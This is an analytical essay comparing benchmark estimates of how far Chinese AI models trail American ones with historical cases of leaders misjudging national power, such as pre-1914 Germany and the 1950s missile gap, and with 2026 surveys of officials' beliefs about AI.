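CAISI's eight-month figure drew the most detailed criticism. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) trace the large gap to the hacking, puzzle and PortBench results in the table above. CAISI ran only a sample of the hacking tasks on V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically. It scored the puzzles differently from the public leaderboard, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench.

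The three tests that Brand and Lambert dispute made up half the weight in V4 Pro's result. CAISI weights its five domains equally. The hacking and puzzle tests were each the only test in their domain, so each counted for a fifth. PortBench counted for a tenth because it shared the software engineering domain with SWE-Bench Verified.

The Decoder suspects a political motive behind CAISI's report, which shows Chinese models falling further behind, while the Intelligence Index at the time showed a fairly steady gap. CAISI has an official interest in the result. NIST, its parent body, says that a plan issued by President Trump directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and that CAISI's work is part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

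CAISI replies that it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. It also used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had installed the model correctly. This is a good answer to the charge that CAISI picked benchmarks that made V4 Pro look bad. It doesn't settle whether the suite was a fair sample of useful abilities, because an organisation can commit in advance to tests that suit its own country's models.

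Brand and Lambert also object to the simple setup in which CAISI and Epoch AI test models. For coding tasks, a model gets a command line and a fixed budget of tokens, but developers train their models to work inside more elaborate tools such as Claude Code. Better tools might help either country's models more. Brand and Lambert disagree about this. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further behind.

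CAISI's July assessment can't show whether the gap has narrowed since May. GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, while CAISI's May estimate for V4 Pro was a gap of eight months. But the July results don't include a test of abstract reasoning, one of the domains where V4 Pro had done badly. CAISI also used a special prompt from Z.ai, GLM's developer, for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

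### Who released last

A country looks closest to the leader just after one of its companies releases a model. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* notes that Kimi K3 fell from third on the Intelligence Index in July to ninth by September, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the LiveBench gap at 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% in October, shortly after the launch of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the Intelligence Index, the best American model led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 12 points in late October and by 18 in late November, by which time the index included Claude Fable 5.2.

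The choice of American model matters as much. Claude Opus 4.6, Arena's leader in March, scored 999 in CAISI's evaluation. That is 199 points above V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a task were about three times V4 Pro's. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 261 points higher than Opus 4.6, which widens the gap with V4 Pro to 460 points.

SemiAnalysis attributes such jumps to longer cycles in which each era of AI begins when a leading company makes a research advance, most recently in agents. Researchers then write benchmarks that separate the models of the day. Developers improve on those benchmarks until nearly all of them do well, and the gap appears to close. Then a new kind of model appears, and the cycle starts again. On this view, we can learn little about the next era from a narrowing gap on an old benchmark.

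### Strong overall, weaker at hacking

Kimi K3's third place in July came from an index that, according to scaling01, gave 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. A week after the model's release, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking skill (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They had Kimi K3 attempt "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable models completed it six and seven times.

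The difference was even larger on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

These results are preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. They also don't show that Chinese models are always weakest at hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older, but lagged by about six months overall. Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing efficient code for AI chips, but it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance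 gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single "distance" because this hides which abilities the models have.

### Which version of a model?

The institutes ran these hacking tests with the American models' system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The public can only use the versions with safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open-weight Chinese model can run it without such filters. The tests therefore show what an American company or agency could do with its best model. For an ordinary criminal, the gap between American and Chinese models may be smaller.

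Unreleased models complicate the comparison. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, possibly in a different version, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. Counting from that date would add six weeks to the 11-month forward lag. In July scaling01 argued that American companies were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about models with dangerous hacking or weapons skills, and that this made China look closer than it was.

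Public release dates understate the gap only if American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do. If an American developer waits three months before release and a Chinese one waits one month, the release dates understate the lag between them by two months. If both wait equally long, the delays cancel out. Nobody outside the companies has the dates needed to check how long each one waits.

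### How far behind are Chinese models?

All the composite measures and broad rankings above, including the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, put an American model first, and DeepSeek itself describes V4 Pro as behind. Readers can therefore conclude that the US leads without trusting CAISI. Chinese models do lead on some individual tests, such as Arena's test of building web pages, where Kimi K3 ranked first in July.

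Most estimates of the lag between publicly known models fall between three and eight months. Brand and Lambert read the ECI as showing that open models have trailed closed ones by three to seven months since early 2025. The Decoder cites an earlier British estimate of four to seven months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the high end, but Epoch AI's historical average is seven months. The lowest independent estimate, scaling01's 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index, was made before the switch to mostly private tests.

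Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is much less clear. CAISI's trend lines move apart, while the British institute's estimate of the gap, which was six to ten months at the start of 2025, had since fallen. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI. A forecast that depends so heavily on the choice of index is a poor basis for policy.

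None of these lags measures how many copies of a model each country can run, which depends on its chips. Epoch AI's 7% figure does concern computing power, but it compares one of China's largest data centres with the largest in the world. A country with many medium-sized sites could have more computing power in total than a country with one giant site, so the figure doesn't measure China's total capacity relative to America's.

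## When did leaders' beliefs about national power depart from the indices?

A rival's strength affects a government's policy only through what the government's leaders believe about it. *The Perception of Power* (Wohlforth, 1987) uses Russia before the First World War to show how far such beliefs can differ from the figures. Russia's share of the European great powers' capabilities on CINC's six indicators peaked at 30.6% in 1905, the year it lost a war to Japan and went through a revolution, according to *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior* (Tessman, Peltier and Higgins). Russia's share rose because it had mobilised, and CINC counts soldiers and military spending as strength even when the army is losing.

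One scholar who relied on these data concluded that power in Europe was roughly balanced in 1905 and that by 1910 the balance had tipped towards Russia, France and Britain. But Wohlforth, who studied what diplomats, military attachés and generals wrote at the time, found that they thought the balance was most lopsided in 1905, after Russia's defeats, and began to recover only in 1910.

The gap between beliefs and indices matters for research on the causes of war. In 1972 Singer and two colleagues measured how concentrated power was among the major states and found that a more even spread was associated with more war in the twentieth century. Wohlforth recalculated the concentration score for the eve of the First World War to reflect what contemporaries believed, lowering Russia's share of world power from 18% to 10% and adding the difference to Germany's. The score rose from 0.208, close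 to the lowest value, to 0.244, just below the average of 0.250. He concedes that the 10% is somewhat arbitrary, but the finding is fragile if this one adjustment can weaken it so much.

### Weak now, dangerous later

During the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, officials in Berlin judged Russia too unprepared to risk war. *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (Roads to the Great War, 2021), an extract from an article by Wohlforth, reports that the chancellor, the war minister, the general staff and the kaiser still held this view in 1912. In October 1913 the kaiser told Austria's foreign minister that he would not have to worry about Russia for the next six years. An acquaintance had told him that the tsar had said after a war council that war was impossible before then.

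German officers had news of Russia's recovery. Roads to the Great War (2025) describes their intelligence estimate for 1911, in which they noted that the Russian army was making great efforts to speed up its mobilisation. The Russian government also had its first budget surplus in many years.

In 1914 most German officials still thought little of Russia's existing strength, but they had come to fear how strong it would become. Russia's economy was growing and it had adopted a four-year rearmament programme. In May Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. He said Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies and should fight before that changed. An index of present strength can't capture this fear, even if all its figures are correct.

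Russia's leaders had a similar view of their own army. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, later told a diplomat's aide that even with French support Russia would have been weaker than Germany and Austria together until 1917 or 1918. Although a war minister has reasons to understate his army's strength, his remark and the tsar's suggest that the Germans' low opinion of Russia was closer to the truth than the index's 1905 peak.

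### A formula for beliefs

Tessman and colleagues tried to predict German leaders' beliefs from CINC itself. They start from anchoring, a bias that psychologists have found in many experiments. If people see a number before they estimate something, their estimates stay too close to it, even when the number is irrelevant. Experienced judges and estate agents make the same mistake. In the model, the anchor is what a leader believed last year:

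new belief = (1 − *w*) × last year's belief + *w* × this year's CINC share

Here the CINC share is a country's share among six European great powers, and *w* is the weight leaders give to new data. This weight depends on whose power has changed and in which direction. Tessman and colleagues assume that people accept good news more readily than bad news and revise their opinion of themselves more readily than their opinion of others. The last two columns show what the formula gives for a lasting change of 10 percentage points.

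| News for German leaders | Weight *w* | Change in belief after one year | Time until belief has moved halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany gains | 50% | 5 points | 1 year |
| Germany loses | 10% | 1 point | about 7 years |
| A rival loses | 10% | 1 point | about 7 years |
| A rival gains | 2% | 0.2 points | about 34 years |

Suppose German leaders believe that a rival holds 20% of the great powers' capabilities, and its true share rises to 30%. Their new belief is 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 30, or 20.2%. If the rival's share stays at 30% for ten years, they will still believe it is only about 21.8%.

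Beliefs that change this slowly would soon be outdated, so the model also resets them. After a major war or a change of regime, German leaders replace their old belief about the country concerned with its current CINC share. The model defines a change of regime as a shift of at least three points on a standard 21-point scale of democracy, which includes even the Liberal election victory in Britain in 1880.

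The model further penalizes a country that loses a war to a weaker enemy. For four years, it multiplies the country's military spending and troop numbers by the ratio of the winner's wartime peak to the loser's. Five sixths of the penalty remain in the fifth year, half in the sixth and none in the seventh. If the loser has 1.2 million soldiers and the ratio is one half, German leaders behave as if it had 600,000 for four years, 700,000 in the fifth, 900,000 in the sixth and 1.2 million again in the seventh.

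### Testing the model on German documents

Germany caught up with Britain in about 1903–04 according to CINC, the raw index, but in the model German leaders did not believe they had reached parity until about 1911–12, seven or eight years later. In the model, Russia's perceived power also collapsed after its defeat by Japan and then recovered abruptly in 1911–12, a pattern that does not appear in CINC.

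To find out which was closer to what German leaders believed, Tessman and colleagues went through a four-volume English selection of German diplomatic documents, most of them private letters and dispatches. They found 52 statements about British power from 1904 to 1913. They judged that 41 fitted the model, seven were ambiguous and four did not fit. Of 18 statements about Russian power, 13 fitted and three were ambiguous.

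There is good evidence that German leaders still thought Britain stronger after 1904. Bernhard von Bülow, the chancellor, wrote late in 1904 that British superiority at sea ruled out a German attack. In 1908 he explained that Germany couldn't afford both a great army and a great navy, and that Britain's greater wealth would keep it ahead in battleships.

The evidence for the model's explanation is much weaker. The weight of 50% comes from a psychologist's remark that people adjust their judgements roughly as if they were averaging, and Tessman and colleagues admit that the other weights are partly subjective. They report that the results hold under very different weights. But they compare the model only with raw CINC scores, and almost any formula that makes beliefs lag behind the data would give a later date for parity with Britain. They also coded the documents themselves, knowing what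 the model predicted, although all three coded one volume to check consistency.

The date of parity also depends on which events count as shocks. The last event to reset the belief about Britain is its 1880 election, when its share was still close to its 1876 peak of 38.4%. The Boer War of 1899–1902 isn't counted as a shock, though Tessman and colleagues say that Britain's decline became acute after it. Resetting the belief then would probably have brought the model's date for parity much closer to the index's.

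In the model, Russia's perceived power would have jumped in 1911–12 even if its army had not grown, because the penalty for losing to Japan expires in those years. The documents also fit the jump less well than the count implies. In 1912 and 1913 the general staff and the kaiser still thought Russia weak. Tessman and colleagues cite German fears from 1914, such as the chancellor's remark that "the future belongs to Russia", but those fears were about what Russia would become.

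Another problem is that the model treats CINC as the truth and German beliefs as a distorted version of it. Bülow's reasons were ships and money, and CINC does not measure naval strength or a government's ability to borrow. German leaders may therefore have believed in British superiority because it was real. The British navy blockaded Germany throughout the war, which suggests that the German leaders' belief was a better estimate than the index on this point. If so, slow updating explains little of the seven or eight years between the two dates.

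The paper is a manuscript from 2012 or later, and no journal appears to have published it. Its formula is best read as a precisely stated hypothesis about beliefs, which has had one loose test with a favourable result.

### The missile gap

German leaders' beliefs about national power before 1914 differed from an index created later. In the late 1950s, American leaders largely believed official estimates of Soviet strength that were wrong.

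In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. David (2020), a reconstruction of early American monitoring of Soviet missiles, describes a period in which US intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough. In December 1957 the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had extremely high priority and might be a crash programme.

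The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. According to an internal CIA history, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the analysts had little evidence. They could count test flights, and there were fewer than they expected. A panel of outside experts had predicted 20 to 30 further tests by July 1959, but by August the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace.

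The agencies then produced the central forecast of the controversy, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). They assumed the output of one missile factory for the low end of the range and two for the high end. The table compares this forecast with the revised estimate of September 1961 and with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| ICBM launchers | Forecast, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Estimate, September 1961 | Air Force, September 1961 | Actual |
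|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (September) | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | | about 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The first forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had used test flights as a proxy for deployment, so they assumed that the Soviets, who kept testing their first ICBM, would also deploy it in large numbers. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model.

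Officials also disagreed about what they should be estimating. In 1959 the US defense secretary, Neil McElroy, said that the Soviets could soon have three missiles for every American one. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators suspected that the government had changed the method to make the danger look smaller. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, replied that the agencies also had better evidence. Both kinds of estimate could be useful, but only the estimate of what the Soviets intended to build was a forecast of how many missiles the United States would face.

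### Who believed in the gap

*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists each agency's 1960 forecast of how many ICBMs the Soviets would have on launchers in mid-1961. The Air Force expected 200, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. Bird and Bird point out that the most exaggerated figures came from the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. Air Force generals said in public that the Soviets could destroy America's ability to retaliate, and influential senators, including John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, often supported them.

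Self-interest is only part of the explanation. The Air Force also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and would build whatever that required, whereas most of the other agencies thought that cost and risk would restrain the Soviets.

More analysis did not resolve the disagreement between the Air Force and the other agencies. In spring 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range, judged four other sites possible and found no operational ICBM outside the test ranges. A CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. The Air Force replied that the searchers had missed the evidence. This was hard to rule out because U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. Later that year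 the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 missiles to 700, while the other agencies cut theirs.

Settling the dispute required photographs of nearly every place where missiles might be. In August 1960, the first fully successful flight of the Corona spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. The official estimate for mid-1961 was still 50 to 100 launchers. Officials soon called that figure probably too high, in a document published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

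In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* lowered the figure to between 10 and 25. By then the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain ICBMs. Their new forecast for mid-1963 turned out to be right. The Air Force dissented again and gave a figure nearly three times too high.

Meanwhile the United States had acted on the belief. After the Soviet successes of 1957 it started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and paid for new scientific research and student aid. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and Bird and Bird think it was probably ahead from that year on. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* says the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations both struggled to make policy against an advantage the Soviets didn't have. But the alarm also increased the pressure to find out the truth,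 and President Eisenhower approved Corona in February 1958, four months after Sputnik.

The analysts' next large error was in the other direction: their forecasts in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force, according to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. Analysts could use satellites to count existing launchers, but to forecast future numbers they still had to guess what the Soviet leadership would decide.

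### Gradual change and sudden shocks

The missile gap is hard to explain with the German model. The model's ordinary rule is that leaders barely notice a rival's gains, but American leaders readily believed in a Soviet gain that hadn't happened. The reset rule doesn't explain this either, because there had been no war between great powers and no change of regime. The launch of Sputnik, a small satellite, seems to have affected American leaders' beliefs the way a lost battle would.

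Historians of other countries disagree about how much such shocks matter. *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose, 1998) reviews several of their studies. Aaron Friedberg examined Britain between 1895 and 1905, when its lead over other powers was shrinking. He found that new ideas spread gradually through the government, and that periodic crises sped them up. Each department judged its own field, and officials often relied on simple numerical indicators because these were familiar, even where they didn't suit the question. As a result, Britain's response was halting and inconsistent.

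Fareed Zakaria found that American statesmen in the late nineteenth century changed their view of national power suddenly, and that wars and crises influenced them more than statistics did. Thomas Christensen similarly argues that the Truman administration grasped the extent of Britain's decline only in 1947, when events suddenly made it obvious.

Some of this disagreement may come from the sources. Officials have more reason during a crisis to write about the balance of power, so a historian who relies on their papers may date a change of mind to the crisis even if the change began years earlier. Friedberg's account allows for such earlier changes better than a formula that keeps beliefs almost fixed until an event resets them.

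Leaders can also misjudge the level of a rival's power until a war proves them wrong. Randall Schweller argues that Stalin made his 1939 pact with Hitler partly because he overrated France and Britain and expected them to fight Germany to exhaustion. On this view, the rapid fall of France in 1940 revealed his mistake.

Wohlforth (1993), in *The Elusive Balance*, extended his earlier work to the Cold War. As Rose summarises it, the superpowers repeatedly noticed a shift in power but disagreed about how much influence it entitled each to. Crises followed, then a stalemate and calmer relations, until the next shift. Their perceptions broadly followed real capabilities, but Wohlforth concluded that nobody could have chosen in advance a single indicator or composite index that would predict the details.

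A belief about decline again had large effects in the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms because he thought the Soviet Union was falling behind and that he could reverse this. The full extent of its weakness became clear only as the reforms went on. Wohlforth dated the top leaders' change of mind to about 1982–83. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites an objection by the historian Mark Kramer, who found from Politburo transcripts that the leaders were already apprehensive in 1980. A belief can therefore seem to have changed later than it did because the relevant records were still secret.

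People do not always overrate their own country, contrary to the German model's assumption. Wohlforth (2021) thinks that people exaggerate American decline partly because they measure the United States by different standards than Russia and China.

Slow updating is sometimes reasonable, because published figures contain errors and a leader who knows this should not accept each new one in full. For example, a mistaken troop count pushed Russia's CINC score for 2000 from 5% to 11%. Someone who already believed in 5% and gave the wrong score a weight of 10% would have moved only to 5.6%. If the rise had been real, the same caution would have left their estimate far too low. But errors in the data don't justify weighting a rival's losses five times as heavily as its gains.

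## What do decision makers believe about AI capability, and how far is it from the measurements?

In the spring and summer of 2026, two American organisations surveyed officials and foreign policy experts about AI. Their surveys are the most direct evidence of what these groups believe about AI capability, but few of the questions concern anything that testers have also measured.

### What national security officials think

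*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST invited 350 people with national security experience, and 111 completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

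The clearest questions about present capability went to 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts. Nearly all thought today's AI agents could help experts with analysis (95%) and find software vulnerabilities on their own (92%), and 82% thought agents could match human experts on specific hacking tasks. These beliefs are close to the measurements. In July the two most capable models completed AISI's simulated network attack in most of their attempts. But the question about "specific tasks" sets a low bar, because a single such task justifies a yes.

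IST also asked what the national security community most misunderstands about AI. Almost all respondents agreed that the community underestimates the pace of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. The same official could make both mistakes, for example by underestimating the newest coding agents while overestimating a chatbot that a vendor has just demonstrated.

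However, the respondents were describing their colleagues' beliefs, and people who follow AI closely will tend to think their colleagues are behind. IST did not test what anyone knew about current models. The answers suggest both overestimates and underestimates of AI capability, but nobody has measured how large these errors are.

Several respondents blamed these errors partly on a lack of government testing. They said the government had no independent way to benchmark the best models or check how they behave before using them for critical military work, so it had to rely on companies' claims. But CAISI had published results for 35 models in May, while the survey was running. The respondents either did not know of CAISI's work or did not think general benchmarks answered their question. The second objection would be fair, because a model's score on mathematics problems is little evidence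 of how it will behave inside a targeting system.

The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. These dates are close to those of professional forecasters, which IST takes as a sign that different groups have noticed the same leap in capability. The dates may also be close because respondents had read the professional forecasts. IST asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such AI, and 17 people gave these years in an impossible order, such as a 10% date after the 50% date, so at least some of the forecasts are rough impressions.

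IST recruited respondents through its own contacts and their suggestions, which favours people who already think AI is important. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. All the answers came before late July and early August, when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported security incidents during their model tests.

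Such a sample can show which beliefs exist among people close to decisions and how much those beliefs differ. The middle half of respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at between 15% and 75%. But the survey can't show what share of American officials hold any of these views, and it provides no evidence about Chinese officials. The answers are also confidential, so nobody can link them to decisions.

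### Foreign policy experts on 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes at about the same time. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses. The main question about capability was how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems of the day, in 2035. On a scale from two or three actors to dozens, 46% leaned towards a few and 54% towards many. Only 10% answered near the middle.

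The narrow majority depends on CFR's oldest members. Only 32% of the 95 respondents aged 65 or older expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64 and 61% of the 65 aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, the majority would have reversed, with about 57% expecting concentration.

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) suggests that the split reflects two incompatible views of how AI develops. If more computing power keeps producing better models, only a few actors will be able to afford to build frontier models, whereas technical breakthroughs could make those models smaller and cheaper. But both are already happening, since the largest training runs keep growing while the compute needed for any fixed level of capability falls.

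The answer therefore depends on what a respondent means by "frontier". The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, defines the frontier as moving over time, but a respondent who pictured today's best models could reasonably expect dozens of actors to be able to build them by 2035. The questionnaire has no question about what AI can do now, so we can't use it to tell whether the experts overestimate or underestimate current models. Their forecasts can't be checked until 2035.

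### Reactions to Chinese models

Beliefs about China are easier to compare with measurements, because politicians and journalists state them in public and testers keep estimating the gap.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value after the release, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. But share prices are an imprecise guide to beliefs about capability, because a cheap, good model could hurt American companies' profits even if their own models were still better.

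R1 justified some of the alarm, since it soon seemed to match OpenAI's o1, but China stayed at least four months behind on the ECI throughout 2025.

The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 was similar. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) concluded that America's lead was "shrinking by the month". It relied mostly on Arena votes, in which K3 had beaten every leading American model at front-end coding. It also warned that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate how well it worked in practice. In August, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, described the American alarm as close to panic.

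By then British and American testers had found K3 well behind at hacking, and by September newer models had pushed it down the Intelligence Index. The belief in a small gap persisted. The Korea Times article that reported the drop quoted Samm Sacks, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". The drop does not refute her, because rank depends on how many models score higher, not on how much higher they score.

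American officials have also made the opposite claim. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a June podcast, opens with President Trump saying the US is leading China "by a lot". Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially", and interior secretary Doug Burgum says the US "cannot lose" the race. None of them gives a number, so it is hard to say which measurement would prove them wrong. The host adds that the administration often uses the race to explain why it wants more power plants and less regulation. Statements made for that purpose are weak evidence of what the speakers believe.

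In a joint report in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that one could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind", especially in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding from September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

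The committees' example implies a lag of about five months, only slightly less than six. The word "safely" matters more, because a lag of any length gives little protection once the model being matched is dangerous. Their claim fits CAISI's finding in July that an earlier Zhipu model was about four months behind at hacking. It does not show that China has caught up with Mythos Preview in general, and one forecast based on the ECI did not expect China to do so before March 2027. The unnamed American developer may compete with Zhipu's free model, though the committees add that NIST found that model to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

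| Belief about China | Compared with the estimates | Has later evidence settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 was a "Sputnik moment" (January 2025) | Too high, if it meant that the US had lost its lead | Yes, American models still led in late 2026 |
| The US lead is "shrinking by the month" (July 2026) | Close on the Intelligence Index of the time, too high on hacking tests | Partly: the lead remained, but the indices disagree about the trend |
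| China is "trailing substantially" (June 2026) | Unclear without a number | No |
| China is no longer safely six months behind at hacking (November 2026) | Close | Not yet |

### Why does China always seem to be catching up?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, tried to explain these reactions in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026. Evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones over the previous year, but Americans kept saying that China was catching up or might win. Qian thinks many people never got over the shock of DeepSeek. They accept that China is behind on benchmarks, then worry that it has some other advantage that will soon show.

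Qian calls these worries the "but China" bundle and finds three common errors in it. People mistake the Chinese government's ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capability, and a few striking examples for the whole picture.

Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though some prominent researchers, including the head of Moonshot AI, have returned to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but its industry uses almost two thirds of that, and more power doesn't provide the advanced chips that China lacks. China doesn't have a large advantage in data either. Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of web content, so companies in both countries train their models largely on the same Western internet.

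The argument about chips is the strongest of these, because an AI company can do little with electricity if it has no chips. Qian's other point about electricity, that China has less of it per person, is weaker because a data centre needs spare capacity on the grid. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says on the Brookings podcast that China has more spare capacity. The figure of 87 out of 100 leaves out everyone who trained in China and never left.

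Qian also tends to treat a lasting lag as evidence against catching up, but a country whose lag shrinks from ten months to five is catching up, even though every evaluation along the way shows it behind. Repeated findings of a lag refute the belief that China has drawn level, but not the belief that it is getting closer. That second belief depends on the trend, and the indices disagree about the trend.

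Alternatively, the worried officials may be right about something that benchmarks and indices of each country's best model don't measure. Edelman says that while Americans look at benchmarks, the Chinese "are wiring the factory floor", and he thinks that power comes from spreading AI through the economy. The Harvard Kennedy School reports that several Chinese robot makers have passed 1,000 units and have contracts with large manufacturers such as the carmaker BYD. Gul stresses that China has dozens of strong AI companies rather than a few champions.

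Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, goes further in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* and suggests describing capability by the tasks particular users can get done. Some tasks are possible only with an American model. But a user who needs a strong model on their own computers, without asking its developer for permission, may have to choose a Chinese one. The House committees partly agree, since they found that the US lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance the market wants.

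These advantages matter, but they belong to a country or help certain users, and the evidence for them is thinner than the evidence about models. A count of 1,000 robots doesn't show how well they work or how many robots American companies have built. A minister who says that China leads in using AI may be right, but the ECI can't be used to confirm or refute the claim. It would be a mistake to cite robots and power stations as evidence that Chinese models are about to overtake American ones.

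### New papers about old models

A belief can also be out of date because the evidence behind it was old when published. Doctors, lawyers and the officials who regulate them often learn about AI from academic papers. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models in such papers were behind the best available.

They searched a catalogue of research papers for work published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that had tested a named language model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law or coding. For 12,668 of them, Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate

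gap = ECI of the best public model at the time of the test − ECI of the best model tested

The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. This is more than the 8 points by which the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in 2026, so a doctor who reads about AI in journals may be reading about models that are further behind the leading models than China's are. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

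But the size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place, as the table shows. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

| Assumed or stated date of the test | Median gap in ECI points | At 14 points a year |
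|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 | about 13 months |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 | about 9 months |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 | about 3 months |
| Date stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 | about 3 months |

The papers that state a test date give the most reliable estimate of how old the models were when researchers tested them, although those researchers may be more careful than most. The top row shows roughly how far behind a typical paper is when readers can first see it. Many papers also introduce error by saying only "ChatGPT", which the main analysis counts as a model from 2023. Choosing the version by date instead lowers the median from 10.45 to about 9 points. The lag appears under every assumption, but the nine-month figure is uncertain.

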